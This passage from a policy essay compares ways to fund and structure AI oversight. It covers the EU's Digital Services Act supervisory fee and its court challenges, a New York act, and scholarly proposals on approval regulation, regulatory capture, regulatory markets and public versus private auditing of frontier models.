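The EU already charges large technology companies for their supervision, although not under its AI law. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes the largest platforms and search engines pay the European Commission a yearly fee. The Commission estimates its supervision costs and divides them among the services, mostly by number of EU users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The Commission set out to raise about €45 million in the first year.

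The cap on the fee protects companies from a regulator that charges too much, but because it is based on net income, a provider that makes a loss pays nothing. The profitable companies cover its share, which Meta complained about after the first bills went out. An AI fee with the same cap could exempt a developer with billions in revenue and some of the most capable models if it spent more on training than it earned. A revenue test like New York's avoids this.

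Companies have also challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the law itself intact and kept the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. If the court hadn't kept the fees in place, the Commission might have had to return money it had already spent. New York should be careful, because its act leaves the whole method for dividing the cost to DFS.

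The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 43 of the Digital Services Act for developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed charging companies when it tests certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Those charges would pay for testing particular products, not for the AI Office's supervision of frontier developers. The European Parliament and the member states would have to pass a new provision to create a yearly supervisory fee.

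Until then the AI Office depends on the EU budget, so governments and the Parliament can limit its staff by refusing new posts. A fee would reduce that dependence. It might also give American companies and their government another payment to dispute, when the Commission already faces threats over its fines. Both sources could fund AI supervision, with a rule against cutting one because the other has risen.

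### Whether AI should have an approval regulator

Who pays for review matters more if the reviewer can block a release. New York's office can't refuse to approve a model, so a developer has little to gain from a lenient reading of its quarterly summary. A regulator like the FDA would control when companies could start earning money from a model.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, examined this idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue, for four main reasons, that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly.

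An AI product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed chemical formula, but a developer can keep changing a model after release, and the model's abilities depend on the tools around it. This complicates fees as well as licensing. If a review body charged for each release, developers would have a reason to call a new model a minor update. An annual charge on the company, like New York's, removes that motive.

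**Nobody knows how likely the worst AI harms are.** Drug reviewers can compare side effects with past trials, but some AI risks have no track record for estimating their probability, so it is unclear which experiments a licence should require. Reviewers may then rely on the people who know the models best, most of whom work for the developers. Public funding wouldn't remove that reliance, although it could pay for independent research.

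A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, but an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen can harm people who have never used one. The public therefore has a stake in the review that customers' decisions don't reflect, which is a good argument for funding part of it publicly.

One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may sell the finished product, and each affects the risk. The New York act charges only the large companies that train frontier models. This keeps billing simple, but those companies may fairly ask why others that build risky products on their models pay nothing.

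Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests. Supporters of approval can reply that the FDA also learned by regulating. Under its 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the agency hadn't objected within 60 days, and Congress didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1962. An AI regulator could start with a similar power to object. But unlike a drug, a model can't be recalled once its weights are on thousands of computers.

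Scholars on both sides worry about regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out rivals. A costly licence could protect today's leading AI developers in this way, even if every reviewer were honest. Exempting small companies, as New York does for those with revenue below $500 million, helps, but a start-up can train a dangerous model before it reaches that threshold.

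For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. These opinions about what might happen don't show that capture has occurred. But both channels work through access to politicians, and a company can use them whether or not it pays a fee.

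Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators, and require companies to buy those regulators' services. Competition could produce better tests than a slow public agency would. It could also favour whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy, so the plan works only if the government checks results and revokes licences.

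Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes in other industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need deep access to the model. Private auditors could handle governance, security and tests that use only a model's outputs. They estimated that public bodies in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. Under that division, a company could not end the government's tests by changing its auditor, provided the law guaranteed the government access and the testing budget didn't depend on that company.
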